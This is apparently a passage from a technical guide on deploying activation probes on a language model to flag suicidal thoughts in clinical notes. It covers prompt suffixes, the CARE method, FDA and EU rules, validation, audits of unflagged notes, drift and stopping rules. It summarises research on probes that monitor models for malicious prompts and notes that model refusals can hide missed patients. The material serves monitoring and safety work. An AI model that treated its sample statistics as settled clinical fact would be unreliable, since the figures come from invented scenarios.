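An ordinary probe is the sensible default for the hospital, which can also compare it with an SAE probe on validation notes. SAEs may be more useful for inspecting the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature responding to question marks was among the best at separating their two classes, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, which probably helped the ordinary probe reach 0.999. A feature that responds to "safety planning" would expose the crisis form in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues found such problems without SAEs, so the hospital doesn't need to train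 one just for this.

### A poor reading position

The model may represent the concept but store little information about it at the token the probe reads. For long records, better pooling is the first thing to try. Another option is to add an instruction and read the activation after it.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI asked a version of GPT-4o whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and trained a probe on the activations that followed the question. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe and generalised better, but it required running the model on each passage again.

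David and Fomin found a version that needs less computation and tested which part of the instruction matters. Their software adds a short suffix after the user's message, reads the activation at its last token, then discards the suffix so that the model's reply doesn't change. The main suffix was an instruction to begin the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another offered only the labels A and B, with no explanation. For comparison, one suffix was an instruction to read the message carefully, and one was a statement that the ocean covers most of the planet.

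The researchers trained a new probe for each suffix and tested it on nine datasets with malicious prompts, leaving each out of training in turn. The table gives the average change from having no suffix, in percentage points (AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100):

| Suffix | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Sensitivity at 1% false positives, Llama | Sensitivity at 1% false positives, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
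| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

On a third model, Qwen, AUROC was already about 94 and no suffix raised it by much more than a point.

The probe ranked prompts about as well with the labels A and B as with the real class names, so the gain in ranking can't come from mentioning maliciousness. David and Fomin attribute the gain to the request to classify, which seems to make the model gather information that distinguishes inputs at the point where the probe reads.

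That can't be the whole explanation. On Llama, a suffix asking the model to classify the message by length lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, so asking for a classification can also shift the representation in the wrong direction. Meaningless labels don't specify what to distinguish, and a model with safety training may well default to harmfulness. David and Fomin raise this possibility but leave it open. If they are right, the labels A and B might not help with a concept such as suicidal thoughts, which the model is less likely to single out.

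Part of the benefit also comes from adding text, whatever its content. Across four probes that pooled all the tokens, the fact about the ocean raised AUROC on Llama by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the real class names. On Gemma, the gains were 2.0 and 2.7. The extra tokens may give the model more room to summarise the preceding text.

A suffix that names the real classes is the safer choice, because it did best at the strict threshold on both models in the table. The hospital could use the question "Does this note record suicidal thoughts in the past seven days?" Adding a suffix changes the activation that the probe reads, so the hospital would have to train a new probe and set a new threshold. All the tests used chat prompts, and nobody has shown that a suffix helps on clinical notes.

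### A concept that varies by setting

Sometimes a separate probe trained at each clinic works there, but no single probe works at all of them. The model may represent the concept somewhat differently in each clinic's notes. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this case, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE). ICLR 2026 lists an earlier version as *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*.

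CARE learns one direction, w₀, that all settings share and an extra direction, rₛ, for each setting s. It removes from rₛ any part that points along w₀, so the two are at right angles, and scales both to length 1. An activation x then has two scores:

shared score = w₀·x + b₀

combined score = w₀·x + rₛ·x + b

Training fits both directions together so that the combined score predicts the label. An optional term penalizes large differences between settings in how well the shared score works. Unlike the combined score, the shared score can be used without knowing the setting.

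For harmful prompts, the two settings were direct requests and disguised ones, which used role-play or hypothetical stories. In the training data 95% of harmful prompts were disguised and 95% of harmless ones were direct. A classifier that detected only the style would therefore be about 95% accurate on similar data, 50% once style no longer went with the label, and 5% when the link was reversed. These are the results for the two-billion-parameter Gemma model:

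| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| Best existing method for a single stable direction | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| CARE, shared score | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, combined score | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The shared score lost 3.5 points on familiar data but gained 35 on reversed data. It also had the highest accuracy on 400 prompts from a dataset not used in training, at 79.7% compared with 66.5% for the best alternative.

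On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the shared score's accuracy on reversed data was 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another. This beat the alternatives but was no better than chance. On the new dataset, it beat the best alternative by only 3.0 and 3.5 points.

In the Gemma test, using information about the setting improved detection when the link between style and label stayed the same, but made it much worse when the link disappeared or reversed. This is odd for a method meant to preserve real differences between settings. The extra directions probably captured the misleading link, so discarding them leaves a cleaner shared direction.

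An experiment on a grammar task raises a further doubt about why CARE works. Karlekar and colleagues flipped half of the setting labels at random, which made them uninformative. On reversed data, the shared score's accuracy barely changed in one model (from 77.6% to 75.0%) and rose in the other (from 83.5% to 88.0%). Logistic regression had scored 7% and 19%. The researchers present this as robustness to labelling errors, but it also means most of the gain on this task came from something other than knowing the settings, perhaps from fitting two directions of fixed length instead of one.

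CARE is worth trying when each clinic has both positive and negative notes. It can't help with the hospital's first collection, in which every crisis note was positive. The hospital should also run CARE once with the clinic labels shuffled. If the result is just as good, differences between the clinics were not the problem. Another useful check is to swap the extra directions between clinics. Accuracy should fall if those directions capture real information about each clinic.

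### When to give up on the probe

Before the first repair, the hospital should set the minimum sensitivity and maximum number of flags it will accept, and limit the number of repair rounds. Each round uses up a set of labelled notes, and with enough attempts some version of the probe will pass by luck.

If the concept is mostly a matter of wording, a text classifier may work better than a probe. Tsatsos's harmful-request probes beat a text-only classifier on a second set of prompts by 0.03 to 0.20 in AUROC, depending on the model. For the model with the 0.03 lead, the two confidence intervals overlapped. A lead that small hardly justifies running an eight-billion-parameter model on every note. If a word-only classifier is too crude, the hospital can fine-tune a small language model, as Goodfire did for its comparison.

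Goodfire argues that probes are still worthwhile when an organisation wants many detectors, because each new probe on the same model requires few extra resources and leaves the others unchanged. A hospital that wants to detect only suicidal thoughts does not get this benefit.

A language-model reviewer suits cases that require careful reading, such as whether "some thoughts two days ago" refers to the patient or to a relative. It needs a definition and enough labelled notes to test it, but no training set. It should usually be a stronger model than the one being probed. Goodfire's probe had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% when the team asked the same model to find the personal data. Larger models came close to the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much. That could make them too expensive for millions of messages a day, but not for a few hundred notes. Tillman and Mossing also consider asking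 the model directly a reasonable baseline when computing cost isn't a constraint, though probes with enough training data did substantially better.

Either replacement has to pass the tests the probe failed, since a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognise the crisis form as easily as the probe did. If clinicians can't agree on the labels from the notes alone, no classifier will solve the problem, and the hospital would do better to have nurses ask every patient and record the answer.

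## Checks before and during clinical use

The fictional hospital's probe has passed its tests, and the hospital freezes the whole setup, from the language model to the threshold. But staff gathered the test notes with the probe in mind. In daily use, the probe will run on whatever notes arrive, and its mistakes will affect patients.

### A written purpose

The hospital should first write down what the probe is for and which texts it may read. An invented statement might look like this:

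| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find notes that record suicidal thoughts in the seven days before the note's date, so that a nurse can check whether anyone followed up |
| Texts | Signed notes in English about adults, from the crisis team, the follow-up clinic and the emergency department |
| Excluded texts | Patients' own messages, notes about children, discharge letters, notes drafted by AI scribes |
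| User | A psychiatric nurse, who reads every flagged note within one working day |
| Forbidden uses | Treating an unflagged note as evidence of safety, predicting suicide attempts, deciding on discharge |

The hospital can add excluded texts to the permitted list once it has tested the probe on them. Until then, the software should mark them "not scored". If it leaves them unflagged, staff can't tell an unscored note from one that scored low.

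Writing down the probe's purpose also shows how limited its benefit is. In every note the probe should flag, a clinician has already recorded the suicidal thoughts. The probe helps only if no one has followed up, or if the person who needs to know hasn't read the note.

### Rules that depend on the purpose

In the United States, the purpose largely decides whether the probe counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration sets out its view in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding. Software for health professionals escapes regulation as a device if it meets four conditions:

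1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or discharge summary.
3. It supports a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently.

A probe that reads notes easily meets the first two criteria for exemption. The other two are harder to meet because the FDA counts software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The agency reasons that people under time pressure can't check the basis for an alert. The guidance does not mention suicide, but a same-day alert for suicidal thoughts looks very similar. A monthly list for routine chart review would have a better case for exemption, though not if staff used it as an alarm.

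The FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition with a plain-language account of the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data and the validation results. One of its examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The software still counts as a device, partly because users can't find out how independent the training and validation data were or which variables influenced a recommendation.

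That last requirement is hard for a probe to meet because its score is a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers. The guidance doesn't cover activations, so the hospital has no official standard to follow. Showing the nurse the highest-scoring passage would not explain the score, but it would let the nurse check the conclusion against the note. When the note states the concept outright, this is probably more useful than an account of the model's internals.

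If the probe counts as a medical device, the hospital could seek advance approval for some later changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely effects. A new threshold or a retrained probe might fit such a plan. The plan should also cover updates to the language model.

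The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that is itself a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside conformity assessment. The maker's duties then include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. These duties apply to the whole system and include no specific test for activations. The Act's original text applied them to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so a European hospital should check which date is in force before making plans.

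Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should report about a study. TRIPOD+AI covers clinical prediction models, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in healthcare, and DECIDE-AI covers the early use of AI decision support with real patients. They are relevant to different stages of the hospital's work. The hospital should also report the technical details it records for its model-update checks.

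### The frozen probe at other sites

After the leave-one-dataset-out tests, the hospital needs to test the probe and threshold it will actually use at sites that contributed nothing to training. The FDA recommended in its December 2024 guidance on planned changes that test data generally come from multiple sites other than those used for training.

Testing at one extra site rarely covers every kind of difference. Wan and colleagues distinguish tests in a new place, at a later time, with data collected by another method, and on patients with milder or more severe illness. Testing on notes from another crisis team would mainly show whether the probe works in a new place. Testing on notes from an outpatient clinic would also show whether it can detect a passing remark in an otherwise ordinary note.

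To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points at one site, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 positive notes.

If 1% of notes are positive, getting 138 positives means labelling about 13,800 randomly drawn notes. At the speed of the Australian triage study, this would take 276 person-hours. The number of positives varies by chance, so the hospital would have to draw about 16,000 notes to be 95% sure of getting 138.

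A test of psychiatric software in Colombia shows what a second site can reveal. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, fine-tuned 11 language models to find mentions of psychiatric concepts, including suicidal ideation, in Spanish notes from one hospital. They also trained a twelfth, Mistral-small-psych, on synthetic text. They then tested all 12 on 309 documents from a second hospital. None was an activation probe. These are averages over 97 concepts for three of the models, with the first hospital's result before the second's:

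| Model | Share of flags correct | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.88, then 0.86 | 0.81, then 0.80 | 0.83, then 0.81 |
| Mistral-small-psych | 0.84, then 0.83 | 0.79, then 0.68 | 0.81, then 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89, then 0.82 | 0.76, then 0.58 | 0.81, then 0.65 |

Most of the loss was in sensitivity. For Mistral-small-psych, the share of its flags that were correct hardly changed, so a hospital that reviewed only the flagged notes would not have noticed that the model was missing many more mentions.

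The averages are rough because a concept could be included with as few as three positive documents at each hospital. The two hospitals also supplied different sections of their notes, which may explain part of the drop. The models detected mentions of a symptom, whether or not the patient currently had it. Frydman-Gani and colleagues therefore warn against reading the raw output as current symptoms, but the fictional hospital would want to use it that way.

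### Crisis benchmarks

Public benchmarks are an easier way to test whether a probe can tell current suicidal thoughts from past ones. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) contains Reddit posts covering seven kinds of crisis, including active and passive suicidal ideation. Mental health professionals labelled 600 test posts and marked each crisis as ongoing or past. They counted only the writer's own experiences, so a post about a friend's crisis was labelled negative.

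These choices match the hospital's definition well, but the benchmark can't replace a test on clinical notes. Only about 31% of the test posts contain no crisis, so the benchmark is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect when 99% of notes are negative. Reddit posts also lack crisis forms, copied paragraphs and phrases such as "SI x 2 wks, no plan".

There is also little evidence that people can label past suicidal ideation consistently, which is where the hospital most needs it. In the one round where two people labelled 60 posts with the ongoing and past tags, Cohen's kappa was 0.92 or higher for ongoing ideation but about zero for past ideation. The low kappa probably reflects a shortage of examples more than real confusion, because another measure of agreement that is less sensitive to rare labels was above 0.96. Either way, the round can't show that the labellers recognise past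 ideation reliably.

A psychologist reviewed 131 test posts on which the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This corrects some mistakes, but not those the models shared with the labellers, so the final labels may slightly favour those models. Wan and colleagues describe a related problem, incorporation bias, in which the people who determine the outcome use the same information as the model under test. The hospital's labellers must read the note, but they should not see the probe's score.

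*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger benchmark with weaker labels. Four experts labelled 206 messages, and the language model that agreed with them best, GPT-4o-mini, was then used to label the 2,046 test messages. A probe's score on those test messages would measure its agreement with GPT-4o-mini, so the 206 expert-labelled messages are the better test, despite being far fewer.

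### A company's account of a clinical probe

Infinitus, a company that works with healthcare phone calls, describes something close to a clinical probe in an undated article. A language model first picks out passages in call transcripts that might report harm to a patient. A linear classifier on an embedding model's final-layer activations then checks whether each passage is about a patient's death. The company trained the classifier on about 100 hand-labelled passages, key phrases and negative examples that included the first model's false alarms.

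According to Infinitus, the second stage removed 95.65% of the false alarms "while maintaining recall". The article also describes the familiar failure on new wording, with a few deaths missed when the caller used terms absent from the training data, such as "involuntary disenrollment".

The company doesn't give the counts behind its 95.65% reduction in false alarms. Removing 22 of 23 would produce that figure, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 99%, though the real numbers may be larger. The article describes a validation set used to choose the threshold but no separate test set, and it reports no results by customer or patient group. The main statistical check compares the classifier with others trained on shuffled labels, which can't rule out that the classifier relies on spurious features. The article discusses production use but calls the work an experiment, so it is weak evidence that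 such a probe works in routine care.

### A silent run

Before anyone relies on the flags, the hospital should do a silent run, in which the probe processes live notes but the staff treating the patients don't see the results. This can expose problems that don't show up in a prepared dataset, such as unsigned drafts, duplicate notes or a server that cuts long notes short.

The hospital should count every note that gets no score. This matters especially if a language model reviews uncertain cases, because it may refuse to discuss suicide. In the crisis benchmark, a content filter blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on 14 of the 600 posts, and Byun and colleagues excluded those posts from the model's results. When Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, they counted refusals as negative answers. In a hospital, either approach could hide a missed patient.

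Suppose the probe reads 20,000 notes a month, 1% of them positive, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Positive notes | Negative notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 990 | 1,170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 18,810 | 18,830 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The nurse would have to read about 39 flagged notes a day, which at three minutes each would take nearly 60 hours a month. The hospital should check before launch whether anyone has that much time.

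Reviewers can also use the silent run to measure the probe's benefit by checking, for each of the 180 correct flags, whether someone had already responded to the suicidal thoughts. If staff had acted in 170 cases, the probe would have drawn attention to ten overlooked notes while raising 990 false alarms. That might still be worthwhile, but it is a much smaller benefit than readers might expect from a probe that finds 90% of positive notes.

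Reviewers who discover an untreated patient in danger must report it, even if doing so interferes with the experiment. The plan should name the person they must call. The case still counts in the results.

### Auditing notes without flags

Reading the flagged notes shows how many flags are correct, but not how many positive notes the probe missed. For that, someone has to read a sample of the other 18,830. If the hospital picks 500 of them at random, the chance of finding none of the 20 missed notes is about

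(1 − 20/18,830)^500 ≈ 59%.

An audit of 500 unflagged notes is therefore likely to find no misses even though the probe misses 20 notes a month, so a clean audit is weak evidence that the probe misses few notes. By the rule of three, zero misses in 500 notes is compatible with misses in up to 0.6% of unflagged notes, or about 113 a month. If the probe correctly flags 180 notes a month, its sensitivity could then be as low as 180/(180 + 113), or 61%.

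Missed notes are usually more common just below the threshold, so the hospital can find more of them by sampling that range more heavily. In this invented audit, the scores divide the unflagged notes into three groups:

| Score | Notes | Missed positives | Notes audited | Notes each audited note stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 12 | 250 | 4 |
| Lower | 4,000 | 5 | 100 | 40 |
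| Lowest | 13,830 | 3 | 150 | 92 |

Now the chance of finding no missed notes is only about 3%. But the audit has read a quarter of the highest group and about 1% of the lowest, so the results need weights:

estimated misses = Σ (notes in group / notes audited in group) × misses found in group

If the auditors find three missed notes, all just below the threshold, the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12 missed notes. Without the weights, three misses in 500 notes would give an estimate of about 113.

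A serious weakness of this design is that it estimates misses in the lowest-scoring group imprecisely. Finding one missed note there would add 92 to the estimate, and finding none among the 150 would still allow for up to 277 missed notes. The hospital should worry most about these confident misses, because a probe that depends on the crisis form could give very low scores to positive notes on a new form.

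The hospital should therefore keep the random audit and add the weighted one. Together they would take about 20 person-hours a month. The hospital could also run a keyword search or the word-only classifier over the lowest-scoring notes and read the notes this finds. Those notes aren't a random sample, so the hospital should leave them out of the estimates.

### Results by group

A probe can have an overall sensitivity of 90% and still work poorly for one group of patients. Suppose 5% of notes concern patients who spoke through an interpreter, and positive notes are as common in that group as in the rest. The probe could catch 52% of the positive notes in that group and 92% of the others, and its overall sensitivity would still be 90%.

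This group would produce only ten positive notes a month, so collecting 138 would take about 14 months. The hospital could detect a large gap sooner. If it labelled all 3,000 of the group's notes from three months and the probe caught 16 of the 30 positive ones, the 95% interval for the share caught would run from about 36% to 70%, which is imprecise but clearly too low.

The hospital should report sensitivity and false positive rates, with intervals, by:

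- the language of the consultation and of the note
- patient group, such as age, sex, ethnicity and diagnosis
- note type and clinic
- author, at least by profession and by whether the author's notes were in the training data.

Few nurses will write enough positive notes for a useful estimate of the probe's performance on each nurse's notes, but grouping nurses still shows whether the probe does worse on authors it has never seen.

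A probe needs new validation before it is used on notes in another language, since the underlying model may process that language less well. Frydman-Gani and colleagues point out that less than 10% of the Llama 3 models' training text was in languages other than English.

### Clinician review

Once the probe's flags are in clinical use, a nurse decides what to do about each one before it affects the patient's care. The nurse should see the whole note, with the highest-scoring passage marked.

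The FDA warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. During the review, a nurse might accept a wrong flag, or a doctor might overlook suicidal thoughts because no flag appeared. The second error is harder to notice and could leave patients worse off than before the hospital had a probe, so existing screening and risk assessment should continue unchanged.

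The opposite danger is that staff stop believing the flags. Infinitus gives the example of a reviewer who sees nothing but false alarms for 30 days and then dismisses a real one. At the fictional hospital, staff would get 5.5 false alarms for every correct flag, so this is a realistic worry.

The hospital can measure how often nurses recognise positive notes by adding old notes with known labels to the queue. If the probe's sensitivity is 0.90 and nurses recognise 95% of the positive test notes, the probe and the nurses together have a sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The test notes must never trigger a call to a real patient, so the software should identify them as tests as soon as the nurse has decided.

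### Watching for drift

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while the probe is in use. Four kinds of check can reveal it:

| Check | What to watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Length, vocabulary, headings, mix of note types | Many changes are harmless |
| Scores | The spread of scores in each clinic, and the scores of a fixed set of old notes | Positive notes are too rare to affect the overall spread much |
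| Flag rate | Flags per 1,000 notes in each clinic | Opposite errors can cancel out |
| Confirmed errors | False alarms found by nurses, misses found by audits | Slow, because someone must read the notes |

Li and Groth (2024), in *How different is different*, compared statistical tests for differences between collections of text. One test compared word frequencies. Another used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares sentence embeddings. In simplified form,

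MMD² = average similarity within the old text + average similarity within the new text − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two collections of text is close to zero when they come from the same distribution. Across 12 datasets for training software to find names and other entities, the size of the shift was related to the loss of accuracy, and sentence embeddings were more informative than word frequencies. These datasets differed as much as news does from email, so the study doesn't show that MMD would detect a change as small as a new heading on a crisis form.

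With 20,000 notes a month, even a trivial change can be statistically significant. The hospital should compare each clinic's monthly MMD with that clinic's usual variation between months. An unusually high value can't show whether the probe has got worse, so someone should read the notes.

The flag rate is the easiest number to put on a dashboard and the easiest to misread. Suppose the crisis team adopts a new form that hides many positive notes from the probe, while a new questionnaire elsewhere causes extra false alarms:

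| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Correct flags | 180 | 80 |
| False alarms | 990 | 1,090 |
| Total flags | 1,170 | 1,170 |
| Missed notes | 20 | 120 |

The number of flags is the same, but the probe now misses six times as many notes. The nurses' decisions would suggest a problem, because the share of flags that are correct falls from 15% to 7%. But a drop in prevalence could have the same effect, so the hospital would need the audit of unflagged notes to tell the two apart.

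### Rules for stopping

The hospital should decide before launch which results will make it switch the probe off, because it is tempting to explain away a bad month after the fact. The random audit of 500 unflagged notes can supply one rule. The table shows how often different limits would be reached in the example above:

| Missed notes found in the audit | Chance in a month when the probe misses 20 | Chance in a month when it misses 120 |
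|---|---|---|
| One or more | 41% | 96% |
| Two or more | 10% | 83% |
| Three or more | 2% | 62% |

Suspending the probe after a single missed note would interrupt it needlessly about five times a year. Waiting for three missed notes would often let a serious failure continue for another month. A sensible compromise is, after two misses, to read another 500 unflagged notes within the week, and to suspend the probe after three.

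Other rules for stopping the probe don't require statistics. If the fixed set of old notes gets different scores, someone has changed the setup, and the hospital should stop using the probe until it has repeated the checks for a model update. The hospital should also stop using it if nurses can't keep up with the flags. If a patient comes to harm after the probe missed a note, the hospital should suspend the probe in that clinic while it investigates.

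One named clinician should have the authority to switch the probe off without waiting for a committee. Staff then need to know immediately that it is off, because some may have come to rely on it. The hospital must also search by other means for positive notes that may have gone unread since the last good audit. If an audit fails in March and the last good one was in January, the search must include notes from February.
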